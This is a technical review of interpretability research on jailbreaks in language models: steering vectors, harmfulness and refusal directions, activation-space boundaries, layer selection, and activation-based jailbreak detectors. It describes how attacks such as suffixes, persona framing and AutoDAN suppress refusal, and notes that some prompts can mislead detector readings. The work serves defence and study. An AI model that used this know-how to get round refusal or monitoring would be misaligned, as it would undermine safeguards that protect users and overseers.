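A steering experiment gives better evidence that the jailbreaks have something in common. Ball and colleagues tested steering on successful jailbreak prompts that they had not used to build the vectors, with 20 of each type in the easily jailbroken models. While the model processed each prompt, they subtracted a jailbreak vector from the residual stream at every token. They gave all the vectors the same length and used a random vector as a control. Without steering, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100 percent because they selected only prompts that had succeeded. The table gives the average ASR after steering in five of the models.

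| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors with harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

Jailbreak vectors worked across very different types of jailbreak. A vector built from meaningless suffixes stopped every test prompt in the two Vicuna models and Qwen. Adding jailbreak vectors also made models comply with harmful requests much more often than adding a random vector did.

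Some of the effect comes from disrupting the model generally. The random vector alone stopped between a fifth and almost half of the successful jailbreaks, sometimes because the model's answer no longer addressed the question. Steering also lowered the general knowledge test score of Qwen, which has the best result among the easily jailbroken models, by 16 percentage points, compared with at most 2.8 for the Vicuna and MPT models.

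To find a harmfulness direction, Ball and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words, then took the difference of means between the two sets. In every model except MPT, the jailbreak vectors pointed away from this direction, with moderately high negative cosines. The team then removed the part of each jailbreak vector that lay along the direction. The cosines between jailbreak vectors barely fell, but steering with them became much weaker in every model except MPT. The cosines between the vectors therefore barely reflected a component responsible for much of their effect on behavior.

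### Reduced harmfulness and attack success

Ball and colleagues also measured how far each type of jailbreak lowered the cosine between the prompt's activation and the harmfulness direction. At the end of the instruction, successful jailbreaks of every type had a lower average cosine than plain requests, though the reduction was much smaller in MPT.

Ball and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a jailbreak type lowered the cosine with the harmfulness direction and how often it succeeded. The "distractors" and "poems" types tended to lower the cosine most, yet poems succeeded on only 33 percent of requests in Vicuna 13B and 30 percent in Qwen. A persona jailbreak that lowered it less in Qwen succeeded on 96 percent. They suggest that a model may sometimes represent a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

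This is a weak test in either direction because the average reductions cover only successful prompts, while the ASR covers all attempts. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds exactly when it lowers the cosine by at least 0.2. One type lowers it by 0.25 on 95 of 100 requests and by 0.1 on the rest. Another lowers it by 0.4 on 30 requests and by 0.1 on the other 70. The second type has a larger average reduction among its successes but less than a third of the first type's ASR, even though the cosine reduction predicts every outcome. The result therefore shows that successful jailbreaks differ from refused requests without a jailbreak, but not whether they differ from failed jailbreaks.

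The success rates contain errors too. Two automated judges gave one jailbreak type an attack success rate of 86 percent on Qwen, but Ball and colleagues read the answers and found that the model often just repeated the harmful question. They dropped that type from the Qwen experiments.

### Harmfulness and refusal at separate tokens

Zhao and colleagues take separate readings for harmfulness and refusal, because a single harmfulness reading can't distinguish a prompt that the model represents as harmless from one that it represents as harmful but answers anyway. At the request's last token, they check whether the activation is closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or to that of accepted harmless ones, and treat the result as the model's "belief" about harmfulness. They make the same comparison at the template's last token to measure refusal.

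Jailbreak prompts had low refusal readings overall, but some still had high harmfulness readings. This suggests that some jailbreaks reduce refusal directly and leave the model's representation of harm largely intact.

The account depends on the two directions being different. In Llama 2 their cosine similarity is only about 0.1, but adding either one to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so a refusal alone doesn't show which direction was added. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, where the correct answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

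A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary on LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the effect may be shallow, and that the refusal direction may mostly trigger words that express refusal. If so, a projection onto that direction mainly predicts how the answer will begin.

The harmfulness reading can also be used to detect unsafe requests. The version for the Qwen2 model detected harmful requests in persuasion-based jailbreaks with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag harmful content. A reading that stays high when a jailbreak succeeds is good for catching attacks, but it can't show which ones the model will answer. The refusal reading is more promising for that purpose because it separates accepted from refused harmful requests when no jailbreak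 is involved, though this doesn't show whether it is higher for failed jailbreaks than for successful ones.

### What would reconcile the two accounts

The simplest way to reconcile these findings is that jailbreaks differ in how they move activations along the harmfulness and refusal directions. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured projections onto both directions for successful prompts from three kinds of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same two tokens as Zhao and colleagues, and the results below are for layer 27 of 32.

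| Kind of attack | Harmfulness projection | Refusal projection |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low |
| Automated rewriting | Low | High |
| Request disguised as code | Low | Low |

The persona prompts fit Zhao and colleagues' account, and the other two show the loss of harmfulness that Ball and colleagues describe. The rewritten prompts had a high refusal projection, but the model gave harmful help anyway, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which refusal depends on one projection. The paper's summary, that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, doesn't fit this case either. These results also don't separate successful attacks from failed ones, because the comparison groups were plain harmful and benign requests.

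Chua and colleagues also measured activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The persona and rewritten prompts scored high there on both harmfulness and refusal. The researchers interpret this as the model recognizing harmful content while writing it. However, the plot shows each group's score at the token where it peaks, which favors high values.

The choice of layer could explain part of the disagreement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. Ball and colleagues measured middle layers, such as layer 20 in Vicuna 13B. If the two directions still overlap there, a drop along the refusal direction would also appear as a drop along the harmfulness direction.

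The token at which activations are measured also matters. Ball and colleagues' diagram shows a template tag closing the instruction, and their "last instruction token" may be part of that tag, where Zhao and colleagues would expect to find refusal. Because activations on such tags are tied to refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. The conclusions were similar, but the reductions were smaller in every model except MPT. The original measurement may have included some refusal, which would explain the smaller reductions, but averaging over many tokens could also have diluted a real loss of harmfulness.

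Readings at the request's last token can depend on which token that is. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the instruction's last token explained projections on the harmfulness direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Equally harmful requests could therefore give different readings if one ends in a question mark and the other in a period, and a jailbreak that adds text at the end changes that token. Some signal remained among prompts with the same last token, where projections from models trained on the same data recipe still agreed, with an average corrected correlation of 0.74.

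A decisive experiment would compare successful and failed prompts from each type of jailbreak, all ending with the same words, by measuring activations along both directions at the last tokens of the request and the template in every layer. If jailbreaks work by hiding harm, successful prompts should score lower than failed ones along the harmfulness direction at the request's last token. If they work by blocking refusal, the two groups should match there and differ only at the template's last token. Chua and colleagues' results suggest the answer will depend on the type of attack.

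### Two internal measures that rise together

*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, correlated a similar reading with another measurement inside the model. It trained probes to tell harmful prompts from safe ones by the last token's activation, then applied them to seven kinds of jailbreak on five Llama and Vicuna models. The paper uses "representation deception" to mean the probability a probe assigns to a jailbreak prompt being safe.

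The second measure comes from attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. In Llama 2 7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful prompts and one in layer 26 contributed most to answering safe ones. He and colleagues scored heads by how strongly they favored "Sorry" over "Sure" as the next word. If $S_-$ is the activation of the refusal head and $S_+$ that of the affirmation head, the shift for a jailbreak prompt $x$ is

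$$\Delta A = \big[S_+(x)-S_+(\text{safe})\big]+\big[S_-(\text{harmful})-S_-(x)\big],$$

where the reference values are averages over ordinary safe and harmful prompts. The shift is large when the affirmation head is active and the refusal head is quiet.

The Pearson correlation between deception and this shift was 0.79 in Llama 2 7B, 0.64 in Vicuna 7B, and between those values in the other three models. Both quantities are internal to the model. The model eventually gave harmful help on every prompt in the plot, so attack success did not vary, and the correlation is not evidence that deception tracks it.

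The two measures aren't independent either, so some correlation between them was likely from the start. He et al. chose the words "Sorry" and "Sure" by translating the probe's direction into vocabulary, then used those words to find the heads. The heads also add their output to the residual stream that the probe reads.

The results for individual attacks do not all support the paper's conclusion that every jailbreak suppresses the refusal head. On a scale where ordinary harmful prompts score 1, the refusal head in Llama 2 7B scored 0.9997 under both the suffix attack and the automated rewriting attack, so neither suppressed it. Instead, the affirmation head's score rose from about 0 to 0.98 in both cases.

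For some prompts, the model began its answer with a refusal and then provided the harmful help. These prompts had much lower deception than prompts that the model answered directly, at similar values of $\Delta A$. In one example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few tokens of the answer, and the probe classified the activations as refusal. Both signals faded as the answer went on, and the model then began to help. A measurement taken before the first token can therefore correctly predict the opening refusal but not the attack's eventual success. This may also explain why some successful prompts, such as those in *HARC*, have a high refusal projection.

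*JailbreakScope*, a later version of the work by He, Wang and colleagues, reports the same correlations and highlights successful attacks whose activations stay close to the harmful cluster. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak can work without making a request look harmless.

### A safety boundary in activation space

Directions might be the wrong measure if harmful requests occupy a closed region that a jailbreak can leave on any side. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) argues that they do, based on 32,507 prompts run through Vicuna-7B. The prompts were benign instructions, plain harmful requests that failed to get harmful help, and successful jailbreaks made with seven methods. On maps of the last token's activations, the plain harmful requests formed a cluster and most of the jailbreaks lay outside it. The shifts were largest in the low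 and middle layers.

Gao and colleagues argue, in part, that earlier studies used too few prompts. With 100 examples of each kind, as in *JailbreakLens*, a straight line on a plot of first-layer activations separated harmful from benign prompts, with most jailbreaks on the benign side. When they increased the harmful and benign samples to 5,000 each, about half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts and no straight line separated the groups.

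The larger sample is an improvement, but the maps can't rule out a linear boundary. They reduce thousands of dimensions to a picture, and groups that overlap in the picture may be easy to separate in the full space. The probes in *JailbreakLens* classified held-out harmful and safe prompts with about 99 percent accuracy from around layer 10 of Llama 2 7B. *JailbreakLens* used a different model and a smaller dataset, so the two results are compatible.

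To test for a boundary, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful requests a distance $r$ in a random direction $\hat u$ of length 1:

$$x \leftarrow x + r\,\hat u.$$

Without a shift, more than 99 percent of attacks failed. This share, called the defense success rate, fell as $r$ grew, most steeply within a fairly narrow range, such as 10 to 20 in the first layer. Gao and colleagues take the distance with the steepest drop as an estimate of the boundary. Because this distance increased with depth, they conclude that the safe region expands in later layers.

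That conclusion doesn't follow, because activations usually get longer with depth, so the same L2 distance is a smaller relative change in a late layer. Dividing $r$ by the typical length or spread of activations in each layer would show whether the region grows relative to them. A random shift can also damage the model's answers generally, as it did in Ball and colleagues' control, and a steep loss of refusals would then reflect that damage as well as any safety boundary.

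The defense that Gao and colleagues built on this idea provides a more direct test. It compresses selected entries of the activation toward their average $\mu$:

$$x_i' = \alpha\tanh\!\big(\beta(x_i-\mu)\big)+\mu.$$

The function tanh stays between −1 and 1, so compression keeps every entry within $\alpha$ of the average. Fewer than 40 percent of jailbreak activations lay inside the harmful region before compression, and all of them did afterward. If the region determined refusal, almost every attack should then have failed.

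Of the four attacks in the main comparison on Vicuna-7B, the defense fully stopped only the suffix attacks, raising the share stopped from 4 to 100 percent. It stopped 76 percent of the automated rewriting attacks, 58 percent of those built on a fictional scenario, and 44 percent of those from AutoDAN, a method that evolves readable prompts. Being inside the region therefore made refusal more likely but did not ensure it, assuming the activations of all four attacks entered the region as reported. The original maps have the same limitation as Ball and colleagues' reductions, since they compare successful jailbreaks with plain requests that failed. A failed jailbreak might also lie outside the boundary because its wrapper makes it unlike a plain request.

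## Layer-by-layer differences between failed and successful jailbreaks

In *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of jailbreak attacks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed prompts from the same attack method at every layer to find where in a model a jailbreak succeeds or fails. For each method, they averaged the activations for prompts that got harmful help and for those that didn't, then measured the distance between the two averages.

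The cosine similarity between the activations of failed and successful jailbreaks fluctuated in the early layers and, for most methods, fell sharply at the last one. It fell abruptly near the output for automated rewriting, for an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt, and for requests written in cipher. For requests translated into other languages and for mutated prompt templates, it fell gradually from the middle layers onward.

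A gap between failed and successful jailbreaks at the last layer is unsurprising, because that layer's activation determines the first token of the answer. If successful prompts lead to "Sure" and failed ones to "I", the activations there have to differ. Measuring that difference may add little information beyond the probability of a refusal word.

The size of the gap is hard to compare across attacks because some groups are very small. One attack succeeded on 97 percent of 200 requests to Llama-3-8B, which leaves six failures. Even if successes and failures came from the same distribution, their averages would differ by chance, with an expected squared L2 distance of

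$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{n_s}+\frac{1}{n_f}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the activations and $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the group sizes. With 194 successes and six failures, the typical distance is about $0.41\sigma$. With 100 of each, it is $0.14\sigma$.

Topic is another possible confounder. If an attack works for misinformation and fails for weapons, the averages for successes and failures will differ because the topics differ. Comparing several attempts at the same request would remove this problem. Xu and colleagues may already have suitable prompts, since they made ten for each of 12 questions in a separate consistency test. For ReNeLLM, an attack that hides requests inside ordinary tasks, the reported spreads imply that every question had both successes and failures.

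*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) finds the divergence earlier, in layers 10 to 20, with the largest gap at layer 15. It traces which internal features and prompt tokens contribute to the next-token prediction. Its best predictor of jailbreak success had a correlation of 0.461 and a p-value of 0.010, which together imply a sample of only about 30 cases. The two findings are compatible, because a change in a few middle-layer features might barely affect a raw cosine dominated by large dimensions that all prompts share.

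### Refusal words at each layer

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) identified refusal using a list of words instead of a difference of means. They studied vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and started the list with common refusal words from the models' answers to harmful image-text prompts. To extend it, they multiplied the last token's activation at each layer by the unembedding matrix $W$, which normally turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They added any refusal-related words among the five highest-scoring tokens and repeated the process until few new ones appeared.

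The refusal vector $r$ has one entry per vocabulary token, equal to 1 for the 20 listed tokens and 0 for the rest. The refusal score at layer $l$ is

$$F_l=\cos(h_l W,\;r)=\frac{\text{sum of the 20 refusal-token scores}}{\sqrt{20}\,\|h_lW\|}.$$

These cosines are small because $r$ covers so little of the vocabulary. If all of the roughly 32,000 tokens had the same positive score, $F_l$ would be only 0.025. The cosine also isn't a probability of refusal, because adding the same number to every token's score would change $F_l$ but not the next-token probabilities. The list also includes "criminal", "deadly" and "explicit", so a prompt's topic can raise the score even if the model is not about to refuse.

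To choose layers, Jiang and colleagues averaged $F_l$ over a few unsafe prompts and subtracted the average over a few safe ones. The difference tended to grow in the middle layers and shrink toward the end. They kept the range between the first and last layers where the difference exceeded its final-layer value, which was layers 16 to 29 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. A prompt's overall score is the area under its $F_l$ curve across that range.

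Jailbreaks had weaker refusal scores than direct harmful requests throughout, and their scores peaked later. The peak came later still when the jailbreak included an AI-generated image. Jiang and colleagues report a strong correlation between the layer where the score peaks and the attack success rate, and suggest that converting the image into a form the language model can use delays the safety signal.

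The evidence for this correlation is weak. The paper gives no coefficient, and the figure it relies on shows only averages for four kinds of prompt, which would fall in the matching order by chance one time in 24. The four kinds also differ in wording and in whether they include an image, and either difference could move the peak without affecting compliance. Comparing successful and failed prompts with the same type of image would be a better test of whether delay predicts success.

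The score detected unsafe prompts much better with the chosen layers than without them. The table gives the AUROC for separating three sets of unsafe prompts from ordinary ones.

| Layers used | Text attacks (FigTxt) | Image attacks (FigImg) | Mixed attacks (MM-SafetyBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except the chosen range | 0.630 | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| All | 0.861 | 0.640 | 0.960 |
| Chosen range | 0.925 | 0.830 | 0.977 |

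Some of the advantage may come from using similar prompts to choose the layers. One of the unsafe examples used to choose them asks the model to fill in an empty numbered list in an image, which is the format of the attack behind FigImg.

Results on text-only models were less consistent. In a retest by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, whose own method is described next, HiddenDetect's average AUROC over ten attacks ranged from 0.584 on Llama-3-8B to 0.895 on Vicuna-7B. On Llama-3-8B, its AUROC for simple adaptive attacks was only 0.088, which means those prompts mostly had lower refusal scores than benign ones. This is a bad result for a detector, but the low scores may be a correct measure of refusal, because the same attack succeeded on 97 percent of requests when Xu and colleagues tested it on the same model.

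### Neighbor ranks instead of distances

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, used every layer and replaced distances with ranks. Their method (MTK) starts with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. A quarter of the benign ones only sound dangerous, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. For a new prompt, MTK works as follows:

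1. At each layer, take the last token's activation and sort all 1,600 references by their L2 distance from it.
2. Find the ten nearest benign references and average their positions in the sorted list. The average is 5.5 if they are the ten nearest references overall, and 805.5 if all 800 malicious references are closer.
3. Put the averages from all layers into one list, which Zhang and colleagues call the prompt's trajectory.
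4. Compare the trajectory with those of benign prompts, using an anomaly detector that has seen no jailbreaks.

Ranks help with the growth of activations through the layers. If every activation at a layer is $s$ times longer, every distance is too:

$$\|s\,h-s\,h_i\|=s\,\|h-h_i\|.$$

Suppose the nearest references at one layer are two malicious prompts at distances 2 and 3 and a benign one at distance 4. If the distances at another layer are 20, 30 and 40, the benign prompt still ranks third, but an L2 threshold set at one layer would fail at the other. Stretching a single direction can still change the ranks by reordering the references.

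Ranks also don't show how far away the neighbors are. A prompt far from every reference gets the same 5.5 as a typical benign prompt if its ten nearest references are benign. This matters for jailbreaks because their wrappers can make them unlike both plain harmful requests and ordinary ones.

For one attack, AutoDAN, Zhang and colleagues plotted whether prompts were closer to benign or malicious references at each layer. The different kinds of prompt were similar in layers 0 to 9. The jailbreaks were closer to malicious references around layers 16 to 20, then moved toward benign ones after about layer 22. This late movement is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmful requests the model accepts resemble harmless ones just before the answer. Measurements at layers 18 and 25 could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same prompt.

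MTK's AUROC, averaged across ten attacks, was between 0.923 and 0.953 on each of four models, and it beat seven other detectors in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack. On Llama 2 7B, it detected 95 percent of the jailbreaks tested while flagging 5 percent of ordinary prompts and 2 percent of prompts that only sounded dangerous. When false alarms were limited to 0.1 percent, it detected 19 percent of suffix attacks. Using the later half of the layers worked better than using the earlier half, and using all of them worked best.

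These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The AdvBench dataset supplied some of the malicious references as well as the requests inside the jailbreaks, which could bring the jailbreaks closer to those references. The researchers also tested different numbers of references and types of anomaly detector on three of the same attacks, and the default settings gave the best average AUROC. The average was 0.938 with the default 800 references per class, compared with 0.838 with 200 and 0.906 with 1,600. If the researchers chose the defaults from results like these, the main figures partly reflect that choice.

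The labels also distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones regardless of how the model answered. But MTK's account of jailbreaks predicts that failed jailbreaks should stay near malicious references in the late layers while successful ones move away. Plotting the two groups separately would test this.

### Choosing a layer and direction by cosine

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, choose a refusal direction without reading the model's answers. Like Arditi and colleagues, they use the differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts as candidate directions, taken at several template tokens (here the last five) in every layer. They judge the candidates at the 10 percent of layers (about three out of 32) where harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity.

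Each candidate direction then goes through two tests. Adding it to harmless prompts should make their activations resemble those of harmful prompts, and removing it from harmful prompts should make theirs resemble those of harmless ones. If $a$ and $b$ are the average harmless and harmful activations across the selected layers, $a_+$ is the harmless average after the addition and $b_-$ is the harmful average after the removal, the score is

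$$\cos(a_+,b)+\cos(a,b_-).$$

Siu and colleagues first discard candidates from late layers and those that change the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much. They then choose the remaining candidate with the highest score, which also determines the layer and token. The procedure therefore uses output probabilities but no generated text.

The directions the method chose usually added and removed refusal about as well as those chosen using refusal words. Its main advantage appeared when a system prompt made models refuse everything, leaving no difference between their answers to learn from. When that prompt was present only while choosing among existing candidate directions, the share of harmful requests the models answered after the chosen direction was removed changed by at most two percentage points across six models.

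When the prompt was also present while the candidates were computed, the share fell from 89 to 17 percent in Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 63 to 84 percent in Llama-3.1-8B under the same method of removal. In this setting the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests, so the difference of means can't reflect a contrast between refused and accepted requests. In the Llama model, the remaining difference between the two groups was evidently enough to find a direction that affects refusal.

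Because the rule for choosing layers uses raw cosine, it can rank a layer higher just because the harmful and harmless averages share a smaller component there. In the three-number model used earlier, these averages were (100, 6, 0) and (100, 0, 0), with a cosine of 0.998. If the shared first coordinate were 10 at another layer, the cosine would be 0.857 and that layer would rank higher, even though the gap between the averages is still 6. Siu and colleagues call the 10 percent rule a heuristic that may not suit all models, and in models with weak safety training they restricted the choice to the later half of the layers. They also tested the chosen directions by changing the model's behavior, but this doesn't show that a projection at the chosen layer would distinguish successful from failed jailbreaks.

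### The cost of choosing a layer after seeing the outcome

Reporting only the best layer can greatly inflate AUROC when there are few prompts. With 20 successful and 20 failed prompts, the AUROC of a measure unrelated to jailbreak success varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 0.69. Real layers are correlated, which lowers that figure, but choosing the token and direction from the same results raises it.

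Choosing a layer on test data can inflate its score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect in models of brain recordings. Choosing layers on separate validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer's apparent advantage over the output disappeared.

Picking the wrong layer can also have a negligible effect. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed language models for the characters in words, the effect was between 0.001 and 0.019 for each task. One reason is that several layers may be almost equally good. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), the three best candidate layers of the models tested differed by less than 0.015.

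Separate validation data prevents this inflation, but the chosen layer may still work poorly on other data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for which the usual validation procedure chose layer 5. At that layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.292 on one test set and 0.505 on another. At layer 36, it was 0.000 on the first, a complete reversal of the correct order, and 0.956 on the second. No single layer was best for both test sets. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) also reports that prompts optimized against a reading at one layer can make that reading misleading while readings at deeper layers do not match it.

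A fair test on jailbreaks should fix the layer, token and direction in advance, using data labeled by whether each attack succeeded, because the layer that best identifies harmful requests may not best predict compliance. Every version of a request should go in the same set, either selection or test, and some attack methods should appear only in the final test. The same precautions apply to the layer windows used to score model checkpoints and to claims about the depth at which fine-tuned models diverge.

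*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) follows part of this procedure. It kept paired examples together and chose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on its training data before using the evaluation sets.

The validation data also needs enough successes and failures from different sources. *PRISM* (2026), a study of unsafe behavior in models that use software tools, fixed its layers without using any final test outcomes. But when it resampled the groups of related validation scenarios 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty, 3,491 of the resamples for one layer choice were all safe or all unsafe. That is almost exactly the share expected if every example of the rarer class came from one group out of ten. If so, the chosen layer might detect something specific to that group.

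If there are too few prompts to set some aside, researchers can shuffle the success labels among attempts at the same request and repeat the search for the best layer, doing this many times with a new shuffle each time. The best AUROC from the real labels then has to beat the best AUROCs from the shuffled labels, which were also chosen by searching across layers.

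## Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distances on jailbreak data

Even at a well-chosen layer, the distance from an activation to a cluster of earlier jailbreaks depends on how well the cluster's spread has been estimated. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *SCARCE* how badly this estimation can fail. They wanted to estimate how often a deployed model gives harmful help when a small share of its users are attackers. This required a score that rises as a response gets closer to a jailbreak, so they compared six families of scores on the same data.

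### Six scores on a judge's activations

The data start from 2,016 requests, 988 harmful and 1,028 benign. An attacker model rewrote each request over 20 turns and sent each version to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, producing 40,320 records. A response counted as a jailbreak if Llama-Guard-3-8B assigned "unsafe" a probability above 0.80.

The activations also came from Llama Guard. Wang and colleagues gave it the text of each response, averaged its last-layer activations over all tokens, used a small network to reduce the 4,096 numbers to 64, and scaled each resulting vector to length 1. Because Llama Guard produced both the activations and the labels, a score can match the labels by capturing the information Llama Guard uses to classify responses. Such a match is not evidence about activations in the Llama model that wrote the responses.

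One score, the Mahalanobis distance to the center of the failure cluster, did much worse on jailbreaks than in an earlier experiment on handwritten digits. In that experiment, failure meant that a small disturbance to an image changed a classifier's prediction. The score was among the best five of 13 on the digits, with an average error of 0.000015 on a failure probability of about 0.004.

| Score | What it measures | Mean relative error |
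|---|---|---|
| First principal component | Position along the direction of greatest variance | 2.6% |
| Difference of means | Position along the line from normal to failed responses | 2.8% |
| Fisher discriminant | The same, with the direction adjusted for covariance | 17.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Closeness to the failure cluster | 56.6% |
| Logistic regression | Output of a trained linear classifier | 115% |
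| Rotated difference of means | Position along a direction turned by 90 degrees | 3,996% |

The errors are averages over five attack turns and attacker shares from 0.1 to 10 percent. The reference rates are estimates with an average uncertainty of ±27.9 percent, so the top two scores are effectively tied. Each family is shown with its best threshold, which makes the errors somewhat optimistic. The rotated direction ranks last here, although it was the best score on digits.

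*SCARCE* describes nearest-neighbor and cosine scores too, but Wang and colleagues didn't run them.

### Why a score can separate well and still give the wrong rate

Logistic regression separated jailbreaks from other responses better than any other score, by 1.73 pooled standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance barely separated them, with values between −0.14 and 0.19 across the five turns. Yet logistic regression had twice the error of Mahalanobis distance because of how Wang and colleagues convert a score into a rate.

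Let $T$ be a jailbreak and $A$ the event that a response's score passes the threshold. Precision is $P(T\mid A)$ and recall is $P(A\mid T)$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$P(T)=P(A)\cdot\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Precision and recall come from labeled attack data, while $P(A)$ comes from simulated traffic in which a share $\eta$ of users are attackers. If $P_h$ is the share of attack records above the threshold and $P_b$ the share of benign ones, the relative error is

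$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\cdot\frac{P_b}{P_h}.$$

When one user in a thousand is an attacker, the first factor is 999. If 20 percent of attack records pass the threshold and only 0.02 percent of benign ones do, the estimate is still about double the true rate. A score can therefore rank almost every pair correctly and still give a very inaccurate estimate because a few benign responses pass the threshold.

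The 56.6 percent error overstates how well Mahalanobis distance performed. With the settings carried over from the digits experiment, its estimates were about 0.7 times the reference rate, which Wang and colleagues call a coincidence of counts. Raising the sample size from 20,000 to 500,000 did not change that ratio.

Even the best score needed new labels for a new kind of attack. When Wang and colleagues applied the first principal component to suffix attacks with its old threshold, precision, and recall, the error was about 42 percent. Recomputing precision and recall on suffix attacks lowered it to 2.93 percent. The direction was still useful, but the relation between its score and the jailbreak rate had changed.

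### Noise in 56 of 64 dimensions

The failure cluster had almost no variance in 56 of the 64 dimensions. To keep the covariance matrix invertible, Wang and colleagues added a floor of 0.00001, which supplied most of the variance in those 56 dimensions. Mahalanobis distance divides squared movements by variance, so it multiplied them by about 100,000 in those dimensions and by about 60 in the other eight.

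A shift of 0.01 along one of the 56 dimensions thus adds $0.01^2\times100{,}000=10$ to the squared distance, while a shift of 0.3 along one of the other eight adds only 5.4, even though 0.3 is a large shift for vectors of length 1.

The distance also ignores which side of the center a response is on, so a response more harmful than the center scores as if it were less harmful. The center was also in the wrong place, because the records closest to it typically had an unsafe probability between 0.42 and 0.77, below the 0.80 threshold for a jailbreak. Wang and colleagues tried five other ways of weighting the center, and none stopped the distance from magnifying noise. Computing the distance in only the eight informative dimensions would show how much of the failure remains without the noise.

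The table fits this explanation fairly well. The difference of means uses a direction but no covariance, the Fisher discriminant uses both, and Mahalanobis distance uses covariance but no direction. Their errors rise in that order.

### Choosing a score when the true rate is unknown

Wang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose among scores without knowing the jailbreak rate. They recommend the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from normal to failed responses,

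$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{good}}\,\|\,p_{\text{bad}})=\sum_s p_{\text{good}}(s)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(s)}{p_{\text{bad}}(s)},$$

where $p_{\text{good}}$ and $p_{\text{bad}}$ are the distributions of scores in the two groups. It is large when normal responses get scores that jailbreaks rarely get, and swapping the groups gives a different value. Taking the lowest divergence over the five turns ranked the six families with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. Five symmetric measures, which treat the two groups alike, had correlations of at most 0.09. Among them were AUROC and the standardized gap between means.

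With six families, the 95 percent interval for the KL divergence's 0.83 runs from 0 to 1, and this divergence was the best of 14 candidates. The 0.83 also isn't directly comparable to the five symmetric results, because it uses the worst turn and they are averages over turns. Averaged over turns, the KL divergence drops to 0.66. The Bhattacharyya distance, a symmetric measure, reaches 0.71 when it uses the worst turn, so using the worst turn may matter about as much as using a directional measure.

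Wang and colleagues argue that the divergence works because it gives weight to benign responses that cross the threshold, but the formula gives them little weight. In the earlier example, where 0.02 percent of benign responses doubled the estimate, those responses contribute only $0.0002\times\log(0.0002/0.2)$, or about −0.001, to a divergence that was 2.9 for the best score. The divergence mostly reflects where most benign responses lie.

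### Detectors that learn a projection first

Mahalanobis distance can work well on jailbreak data after a suitable projection. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents two detectors for models that accept images and text. Both use the activation of the last token before the answer, at one middle layer of the model under attack.

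A small network first maps the activation to 256 numbers, $z$. Hua and colleagues trained it to pull together prompts from the same dataset, push different datasets apart, and keep the benign and malicious centers at least a set distance apart. The Mahalanobis detector then fits a mean $\mu_d$ and covariance $\Sigma_d$ to each training dataset $d$ and compares the nearest benign dataset with the nearest malicious one:

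$$s(z)=\min_{d\,\in\,\text{benign}}D_M(z,\mu_d,\Sigma_d)-\min_{d\,\in\,\text{malicious}}D_M(z,\mu_d,\Sigma_d).$$

The nearest-neighbor detector scales every $z$ to length 1. Its score is the distance to the 50th-nearest benign prompt minus the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious one. This score uses the distances themselves, whereas Zhang and colleagues collect neighbor ranks across layers.

Training used 2,000 prompts, and the test used different datasets, including an attack type absent from training. Hua and colleagues also ran both detectors without the network and with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The table gives AUROC, then accuracy.

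| Model and distance | All dimensions | PCA, 256 dimensions | Learned projection, 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, Mahalanobis | 0.950, 79.1% | 0.962, 87.7% | 0.986, 91.0% |
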